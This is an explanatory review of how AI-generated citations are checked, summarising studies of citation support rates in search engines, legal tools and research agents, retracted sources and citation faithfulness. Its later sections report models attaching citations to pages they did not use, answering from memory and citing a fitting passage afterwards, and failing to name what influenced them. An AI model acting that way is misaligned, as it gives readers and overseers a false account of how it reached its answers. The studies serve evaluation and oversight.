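A provenance check tests whether *P*, the source that the author cites, supports the statement *s*. A truth check by search tests whether *C*, a body of sources that the checker chooses, supports *s*. The judge model does the same kind of reading in both cases. Min and colleagues say openly that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source that its users trust, and they score support by that source instead of "global" truth.

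Inferring that *s* is true from the fact that *C* supports it requires assuming that *C* is reliable on the subject, just as it would with *P*. Search-based checkers often don't examine this assumption. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) notes that they typically treat all the sources they retrieve as equally reliable.

The premise matters more as *C* gets larger. *FactCorrector* (2026) formally defines a claim as supported if at least one passage in the chosen sources undebatably supports it. If those sources are the entire web, a claim and its denial can both count as supported. Min and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the texts in *C* don't contradict each other, which is reasonable for Wikipedia biographies but not for a web search.

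Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, measured how much the choice of sources affects accuracy. They gave the language model Llama 70B the same biomedical claims with evidence from different sources. It was right 43.0% of the time with Wikipedia, 55.0% with Google and 59.7% with PubMed, a database of medical research. On political claims, it was right 20.7% of the time with PubMed and 39.4% with Google. Combining all three sources helped slightly on the biomedical claims but did worse than Google alone on the political ones, so adding sources is not a safe substitute for choosing suitable ones.

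The choice of source may matter less for encyclopedic subjects. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia and found that the number of supported statements per text hardly changed. The correlation between the two versions' counts was 0.93 for supported statements and 0.82 for unsupported ones, though similar counts don't show that both versions flagged the same statements.

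A checker that chooses its own sources may find studies that the author left out, or the museum's announcement of its new hours. It can also examine claims that have no citation. Huang and colleagues give these reasons for looking beyond a report's own references, since a cited text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

But this advantage depends on the checker using sources that are independent of the author's. Suppose two websites each get opening times wrong in one case out of ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case out of a hundred. If the second site copies the first, both will be wrong in one out of ten, and the second adds no information. Ten travel sites that took the old opening time from the museum's page would make the false claim look well confirmed. The historian who tried to correct Wikipedia's account of the Haymarket affair faced a larger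 version of this problem, because a search would have returned the literature he was disputing.

Min and colleagues found a case in which PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had won its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, various debut awards. Wikipedia contained the same false statement. The annotators caught the error only because a table elsewhere in Wikipedia correctly listed a single award. Without that table, they would have accepted the statement as true.

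The checker and the author can also share errors from training. EAVer doesn't search when it is confident about a group of claims, and a model without search relies on its memory for every claim. If the checker and the author learned the same mistake from the same web pages, the checker will accept it, and the overseer will have no source page to check.

### Testing a claim directly

Some claims can be tested without relying on what anyone has written about them. Calculation is the simplest method, though it often tests only one step of a claim, and the inputs still need a source check. For example, adding up the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films gives their total length but doesn't show that each running time is right.

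A truth check can test a claim about a computer program by running the program. Ding and colleagues describe FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs them and keeps the ones that score well. AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts a method only if the algebra is correct. In these systems, the result doesn't depend on how convincing the model's explanation sounds. Formal proof is stricter, because a program checks every step of a mathematical argument.

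An outsider needs the right materials to rerun a test. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems. The code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%. Reproducing a run shows that the code gives the reported number, but that number may still be a poor basis for the conclusion.

Experiments extend direct testing to the physical world. They are needed when nobody has published on a question or the published results conflict, because DeepFact-Eval and other literature-based checkers cannot settle such questions. The experimental measurements also need checking. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned how it had identified them. The laboratory had carried out its experiments, and the dispute was about what the samples contained.

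## How often do AI citations support the claims they are attached to?

In a 2026 comparison of 14 models, the pages that leading models cited supported 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model, although nearly all the links worked and most led to pages on the right subject. Studies of search engines, medical answers and legal research tools have also found real sources attached to claims they don't support.

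### Does the source exist?

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for non-existent references among the 111 million in 2.5 million scientific papers. The papers were peer-reviewed journal articles from PubMed Central and preprints (papers posted before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. A program searched for each reference's title in two large catalogues of academic work and found 95.1%. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected titles that the program had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search on Google Scholar found some of those.

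A real reference can go unmatched if its title is garbled or the work is missing from the catalogues. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier share as the ordinary error rate and attributed the rise above it to language models. In August 2025 this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025.

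That estimate is probably low. The program checks only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar lists several papers that cite it, so an invented work can pass once enough authors have copied the citation. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

The percentages cover all references, including those that people found for themselves, so they are not error rates for AI citations. Authors also presumably delete some bad suggestions before posting a paper. Models do far worse when researchers ask them for references and check every one. In the experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references were hallucinated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which checked 69,557 citations from ten models, found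 that keeping only citations that at least three models gave raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%.

Journals don't catch most of the non-existent references that authors miss. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained.

An AI search engine looks for pages before it answers, which should make invented sources rarer. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of eight of these engines by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in early 2025. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every engine an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

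The AI search engines answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly (Fortune, 2025). Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, with ChatGPT Search at 67%, according to GovTech. TechStory reports that 154 of the 200 Grok 3 citations tested led to error pages.

This test measures whether an engine can trace a passage to its source. An engine could do badly on it and still cite the right pages when answering an ordinary question. Some engines also linked to copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News. The original publisher loses readers as a result, but a faithful copy supports a claim as well as the original does.

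### Support in search engines, medicine and law

Liu and colleagues, who defined citation recall and precision, also made the first large measurement of both. In February and March 2023 they collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences on average, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The first figure is lower partly because some sentences had no citation.

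Answers that annotators rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources. Copied text usually matches its source but may not answer the user's question. The study covered only four engines, so the pattern may not hold for others.

SourceCheckup, a study of whether cited sources supported the medical statements in AI answers, reported worse results for medicine. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI financial analysts, summarises SourceCheckup's finding as 50% to 90% of citations lacking full support. But *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, describes the shortfall as one of whole answers, which could have valid links without being fully supported.

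An answer fails if even one of its statements is unsupported. If sources support 95% of a model's statements and the errors are independent, only about 60% of its ten-statement answers will be fully supported. A failure rate of 50% to 90% would therefore be much less alarming for whole answers than for single citations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) checked both the truth and the sources of AI answers to legal questions. They put 202 questions to three commercial research tools in spring 2024, and people with legal expertise scored the answers by hand. The scorers first decided whether an answer was correct and, if it was, looked at its citations. The table shows how they would label answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

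| Answer | Verdict | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

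Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 41% and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mostly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for each of the other two tools. Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote difficult questions, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use.

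The hallucination rates combine false answers with true answers that cite the wrong case. They can't show how often a false answer's source supported it, because the scorers judged citations only for correct answers. Besides supporting the answer, a cited case had to be valid law that applied to the question, so a citation to an overruled case failed even if the case contained exactly what the answer claimed.

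Some of the errors were plain misreadings. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. U.S.*, for the opposite of what the Court had decided. Others would have been harder to catch. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for a Missouri law that made it a crime to camp on state land without permission. The judgment describes that law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down in the same judgment. A checker that read only the passage describing the law would have approved the citation.

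### Fourteen models on the same task

Onweller and colleagues, whose provenance-checking system was described earlier, ran the widest comparison of recent models. They gave 14 models the same search tools and asked each to write research reports with citations in a fixed format. In the table, "Reports produced" is the share of queries for which a model delivered a report with valid citations.

| Model | Reports produced | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
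|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
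| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last measure "Fact Check" and describe it as factual accuracy. Like the "factuality" score in *Nomad*, it measures support, because the judge model compares the claim only with the cited page.

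Broken links were rare for the 11 leading commercial models. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, whereas most of Grok 3's links had failed in the Tow Center's test a year earlier. The tasks were different, but current research agents can clearly provide working links.

A cited page can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. GPT-5.4 cited a relevant page 94% of the time and a supporting page 48% of the time. In roughly 46 of every 100 claim-citation pairs, then, the page was about the right subject but did not back the claim, and a reader who only glanced at the title would probably not notice. The median support rate for the 11 commercial models was 54%.

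Newer models did not consistently score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models, came second overall.

Onweller and colleagues see a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy. OpenAI's models cited the most, and their citations supported 39% to 59% of their claims, compared with 52% to 77% for Anthropic's models. The researchers attribute this to a model having more chances to confuse its sources when it combines more of them. But the two ranges overlap, and the companies' models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

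The study describes a set of 130 queries but may have tested each model on fewer. The share of queries for which a model produced a report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, which 130 queries could not yield, so each model probably answered 30 queries or some multiple of 30. If it was 30, Pixtral Large's support score comes from only five reports. Small differences between neighbouring models in the table may therefore be due to chance.

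### Does more searching help?

To test the effect of search directly, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) two of the models could make before writing. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: support | Claude Opus 4.6: support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
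| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22. Working links and relevance stayed above 92% for both models throughout, so an overseer who monitored only those two measures would have missed the declines.

The two models started at almost the same level, and GPT-5.4 lost more than half of its total between two and ten calls. Its last drop, from 37% to 17%, deserves less weight because the study includes no margins of error or citation counts for each figure. The general decline is more credible because it appears in both models and continues over most of the steps.

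Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the models still find suitable pages but mix up what each one contains. Longer answers could also explain part of the decline. Eswaran and colleagues describe a study, CiteEval, in which systems with document search usually cited correctly, but longer answers had less complete citations. A model that has searched more may make more detailed claims, which are harder to support, or cite more sources for each sentence, which the scoring can penalise.

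### Do the scoring rules make the results look worse?

Shortened pages may have made the published support rates too low. Onweller and colleagues mention the limit of 5,000 characters for relevance but not for support. If it also applied to support, the judge would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence came after the first 5,000 characters.

The treatment of doubtful cases can lower or raise the scores. The judge gives 0 both for unsupported claims and for claims it is uncertain about. The published scores don't separate the two, so a score of 48% could mean that 52% of the citations were bad or that the judge couldn't decide on many of them. But the judge also gives 1 when a claim is "consistent" with the page. A page about a museum's history is consistent with almost any opening time, so a judge that took this word literally would be too lenient.

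The results are probably lower still because the system scores each claim against each of its sources separately. In the cycling example from Liu and colleagues, one source covers the heart and another covers cholesterol. Together they support the whole sentence, but a strict judge would give it a zero against each source. Assigning a citation to the uncited sentences before it can also lower the scores.

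The judge's own errors could matter as much as any of these rules. If 80% of a model's citations actually support their claims, the measured support rate would be 68% with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates from the test of eight judge models. It would be 43% with those of GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected nearly half of the good citations. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

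The support rates are therefore very uncertain, and more of the likely errors lower them than raise them. The 38-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is harder to dismiss, because the same rules applied to both. The rules alone could produce that gap only if GPT-5 Mini cited in a very different style from Claude Opus 4.5, for example by attaching many sources to each sentence that each support only part of it.

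### Newer results and how far the studies compare

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026) supports the suspicion that checking each claim only against the nearest citation misses some good evidence. Other pages cited in the same answer supported a substantial fraction of the chatbot claims studied. Some claims had support only in pages that the system found in its search but didn't cite. A provenance check limited to the nearest citation would reject all of these claims, although the reader could verify many of them by opening another link in the same answer.

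The same study found that support was some evidence of truth, since claims it could not trace to any cited or retrieved page were less factual than claims it could trace. For ChatGPT, it made little difference whether the supporting page was the one cited for the claim. The average factuality score was 3.47 for claims supported by the attached citation, 3.35 for those supported by another cited page and 3.33 for those supported only by an uncited page.

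A more favourable figure comes from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. One in nine of their factual claims lacked support in the cited sources, as Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported in November. That leaves about 89% with support, well above the best model in the test by Onweller and colleagues. The two results can both be right, because the studies measure different things:

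| Source | What the system wrote | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answers from search engines, 2023 | Sentences that their citations fully support | 51.5% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers to hard legal questions, 2024 | Answers that are correct and properly sourced | About 20% to 65% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Long research reports, 2026 | Claim-citation pairs in which the page supports the claim | 39% to 77% for commercial models |
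| Petrova | Google's search summaries, 2026 | Claims that the cited sources support | About 89% |

The result depends on what a study counts. A claim with one good source and one useless source is one success if the study counts supported claims, but one success and one failure if it counts claim-source pairs. Answer length also matters when a single mistake fails the whole answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's tool had more opportunities to make such a mistake.

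The 2023 systems wrote short answers, while the 2026 systems wrote reports from many sources, so the similar figures of 51.5% in 2023 and a median of 54% in 2026 don't mean that citations have failed to improve. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were limited to two tool calls, their citations supported about 80% of their claims.

The ranking of the 14 models, all from before mid-2026, also doesn't predict how their successors perform, given how much scores moved between versions. Finding out would require running the old and new models on the same queries with the same judge. Ding and colleagues describe a benchmark, ReportBench, that would make this comparison more informative because it checks cited statements against their sources and uncited statements against the web, so a model can't improve its result just by citing less.

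## Why can a well-sourced claim still mislead?

Even if every citation in a report passed the support check, some of the claims could still be false, because a source can be wrong, outdated, retracted or quoted out of context. Other claims could be true and well supported even though the model wrote them without using the pages it cites. Those citations would mislead a reader who took them as a record of how the model reached its conclusions.

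### GopherCite: genuine quotations, false answers

DeepMind researchers showed early and clearly that a claim can be supported by a source and still be false. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers a question and supports the answer with one quotation from a web page.

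The system sends the question to Google Search and shows the model text from the results. The model then writes its answer, a page title and a quotation, using special characters to mark each part. Once the model starts a quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the retrieved text, so the model can't alter or invent a quotation. Without this restriction, the largest model copied quotations exactly about 75% of the time.

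Human raters then judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could pass one test and fail the other. For example, the model's answer to why strawberries have their seeds on the outside was that they are the only fruit that do, with a quotation from a page that stated this. The raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. Raters also had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, which added a small truth check that depended on what each rater knew.

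Menick and colleagues used 33,242 rated pairs of answers to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer. The system could then write up to 64 answers to a question and keep the one with the highest predicted score. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. Human annotators' reference answers scored 83.5% on the factual questions. When the system abstained on the 30% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, its results on the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

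The researchers also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% plausible and supported. Raters who saw the same answers without quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, judged only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore plausible and supported but untrue. The original model, which gave no quotations, was truthful more often (31.0%), but its answers were less informative. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was almost the same, at 21.2% without quotations and 22.2% with them.

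When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives this as the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are genuine and both pages are accurate, but the answers don't mention that the first is a slogan and the second is fiction.

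A stricter support check might have caught these errors. The page doesn't claim that Red Bull gives people wings, so the answer arguably fails Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the answers weren't literally true and passed them anyway.

Menick and colleagues also identify a problem that stricter rating wouldn't solve. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because articles exist that debunk the 10% myth. TruthfulQA contains many such traps, so 37% is not an estimate for ordinary questions. The experiment still justifies the paper's warning that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

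A quotation can also mislead by leaving out contrary evidence. A single study looks convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to reproduce its result. Restricting the model to trusted sites would help only partly, because even good sources contain errors and no list of sites covers every subject. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model look for quotations that count against the claim.

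### How good are the sources that AI systems cite?

GopherCite accepted whatever sources Google returned. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured which sources newer systems choose. They gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and evaluated 761,495 citations. A judge model classified each question by subject and each cited page by type, such as research paper, official institution or blog. A fixed table scored each pairing of subject and page type from 1 to 5 for suitability. For example, a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Panels of specialists independently rated the same pairings and largely agreed with the table.

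By this measure, 27.1% of the citations led to an unsuitable type of source. For 19.8% of all citations, this was the only fault. The page's purpose fitted the question, and the page supported the sentence well enough to score at least 3 out of 5 for fidelity. About one citation in five would therefore pass a moderately strict support check despite its unsuitable source. For most models, the share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high on subjects where bad advice can do serious harm, such as medicine and finance, as on other subjects.

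The models that represented their sources most accurately did not choose the best ones:

| Model | Citations that misrepresent the page | Citations to an unsuitable type of source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% | 30.1% |

An overseer who compared these two models only on support would choose Claude Haiku and get many more blogs. Seo and colleagues see a general trade-off between support and suitability. The evidence is weak, because the ten models come from five companies and models from the same company behave alike. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, which suggests that the search engine behind a model matters more than the model.

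Suitability is also only a rough guide to reliability. A blog can be right, and an official page can be out of date, like the museum's page with the old opening time. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model read the source pages and score them on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, authority and freshness. GPT-5's sources scored highest overall among 12 systems, consistent with its low rate of unsuitable sources in the other study. But when the researchers compared the judge with human graders on 45 pages, its largest errors were on freshness, averaging 0.91 points on a five-point scale. Automatic scoring may therefore be least dependable for outdated pages.

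An agent can also find accurate records and still prefer a false summary. *DRNOISE* (2026) found this by planting false summaries among the search results.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a scientific paper, copies often remain available elsewhere without a warning. A support check that compares a claim with such a copy will pass the claim, much as it could have passed the overturned law in *Byrd v. State*.

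In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools about 15 retracted papers in the summer of 2025. They asked first for overviews of each paper's topic, then for a summary of the paper, and finally whether and why the journal had retracted it. In the topic overviews, the tools presented between two and eight of the 15 papers without a warning. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. None of the three tools designed for research did so for any paper.

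Better searching can lead a chatbot to rely more on retracted papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots 93 questions, each based on a different retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT was the best at finding the paper behind the question, and it based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted work, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure may be low because it did not find the papers, rather than because it recognised the retractions. The questions targeted retracted work, so these rates do not apply to everyday use.

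Models can't reliably recall whether a paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models denied the retraction in 82% to 88% of cases. They wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times for 34,070 sound articles. An overseer would do better to look up cited papers in a database such as Retraction Watch, which records retractions even when an online copy of the paper doesn't show them.

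### Did the model use the page it cites?

A reliable page that supports the claim may still have played no part in the answer. GopherCite's format allows for this, because the model writes its answer before it chooses a quotation. If *c* is the retrieved text, the probability of a whole response is:

P(answer, quotation | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(quotation | answer, question, *c*)

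The retrieved text is in the model's context throughout, so the answer may well come from it. But the last factor concerns only which quotation follows an answer the model has already written. Menick and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the answer.

Wallat and colleagues, who defined citation faithfulness, devised a test for post-rationalisation:

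1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers see whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

If adding two stray words to the end of a passage makes a model cite it for a claim, the model is probably matching words instead of recording where it got the answer, since the added words are no evidence for the claim. Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when it had already cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was random. The often quoted "up to 57%" is the highest of these three results, all from one model.

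These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. If the remaining cases were counted as failures to cite the passage, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%.

Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test in September 2026 with a control, which measures how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. The effect of the planted phrase is:

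P(cites the passage | phrase added) − P(cites the passage | phrase not added)

For a relevant but uncited passage, the second term is zero because removing the phrase restores the original prompt, and the model was set to give the same answer to the same prompt. The control makes a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting citations anywhere in the answer, the model cited these passages in every run without the planted phrase and in 79% to 90% of runs with it. Without the control, the 79% to 90% would suggest widespread post-rationalisation. The 55% from Command R+ concerns passages of this kind and had no control, so it is less reliable than the 57%.

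In one example, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages it was given.

The table shows how often the citation went to relevant but uncited passages in this way. The last three columns show the results for the search agents described earlier, which started from the same model.

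| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on correct answers produced no detectable improvement, and a change of about seven points or more would probably have shown up. However, the agents could not run their own searches in the study, and they might cite differently when they do.

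The rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and ways of choosing the phrase, so the lower rates don't show that newer models cite more faithfully. Each flagged case is also open to interpretation. The model was told to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the words after the change, so the model may have cited it in a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check a sample by hand.

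The test also can't show where the answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article both times and changed only the citation. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) investigated this by replacing a fact in the passages, such as a date, with a false one. A model that then gives the false date has used the passages, and one that gives the original date has used its memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to answers from the passages.

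The models sometimes avoided an error by relying on memory. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years away, but in 16.3% when it was more than a century away. The model seems to have relied less on the passages when they were less believable. When it kept the original date, its answer was right, but the passage it cited contradicted that answer.

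Abbas and colleagues found that automatic support checkers could not tell whether a model had answered from memory or from the passages. They argue that no support check could, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. Their argument is convincing for ordinary use, where memory and passage usually match. It doesn't explain their experimental result, because they had removed the remembered date from every passage. A competent support check should have rejected those citations, so the result also reflects weak checkers.

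### When is a correct citation enough?

A correct citation is often enough for a reader who opens the page and can judge it. A reliable page that supports a claim is a reason to believe the claim, whether or not the model used the page. Historians do something similar when they remember a date and then look up a reference for it.

Faithfulness matters more when the reader cannot judge the cited page, as often happens in law and medicine. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that unfaithful citations in these fields can lead people to trust wrong information. A patient who can't assess a clinical trial may accept an answer because it appears to come from one. If the model answered from memory and added the citation afterwards, the trial's quality is little evidence of how the model arrived at its advice.

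Whether an answer came from the cited document or from the model's training matters to anyone who wants to correct a system by changing its documents. Suppose a hospital removes a withdrawn guideline from the documents its chatbot searches. Answers that depended on the guideline should change, but those that came from the model's training may stay the same, with a citation to another document that seems to fit.

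Finally, a model that writes claims first and then looks for support may find support for false ones. In an invented example, half of a model's draft claims are true. If the model checks each claim against one typical page, the page might support 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so a supported claim would be true 90% of the time. If the model instead keeps searching until it finds a supporting page, it might find one for 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. A supported claim would then be true only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61% of the time. The reader sees a claim and a supporting page in both cases, but the claim's reliability depends on how the model found the page.

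### Can models learn to name what influenced them?

One response is to train models to report what their answers depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested this mainly with suggestions from users in *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026). A model's agreement with an answer the user suggested is evidence for that answer only if the model would have given it without the suggestion.

The researchers asked each question with the suggestion and then four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model rejected it, or gave the same answer in at least three of those runs. They left out the cases in between. Each model had to end its response with a line naming what it had relied on, or "none".

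The main measure, balanced accuracy, averages how often a model names an influential suggestion and how often it leaves out one that made no difference. Guessing scores 0.50, and eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues trained each model on its own reasoning and answer, with only the last line replaced by the correct statement. This raised the scores of four open models from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. One of them, trained instead to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, scored 0.74 there but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see.

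These scores should be compared with those of a simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. The rule scores 0.76 to 0.89 but gives users no information they can't see for themselves. A test limited to answers that agree with the suggestion is more informative, because the rule does no better than guessing there. On this test, training raised three models' scores from 0.49 to 0.77, 0.68 to 0.82, and 0.64 to 0.74. The models had therefore learned something about their own dependence on the suggestion, but they still made many mistakes.

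The skill carried over only partly to other kinds of information. A version trained on four kinds, including retrieved passages, also improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on longer passages from another benchmark. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search tools and similar software, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

A model's statement of which information it relied on could not replace a citation. A model that would have named Berlin as Germany's capital without any documents should report that it relied on none, but a reader checking the answer still needs a source. That report would mean only that removing the documents would not have changed the answer, so it would not mention a passage that strengthened an answer the model already favoured. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may read too much into these statements, and recommend that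 in high-stakes settings someone also rerun the model without each piece of information.

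## What does each check wrongly flag, and what does that cost?

Checks also wrongly flag sound claims. Suppose the chatbot tells the museum's visitor that two adults and two children pay €24, and links to a page that lists €12 for adults and free entry for children. The answer is right, but a provenance check that looks for the number 24 on the page will flag it because the number isn't there.

### True claims that no source states

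The flag is a false alarm only if the overseer treats it as a sign that the claim is false. Several kinds of true claim are exposed to this problem, as these invented examples show:

| Kind of claim | Example | Why no source states it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated figure | Two adults and two children pay €24. | The page lists only the separate prices. |
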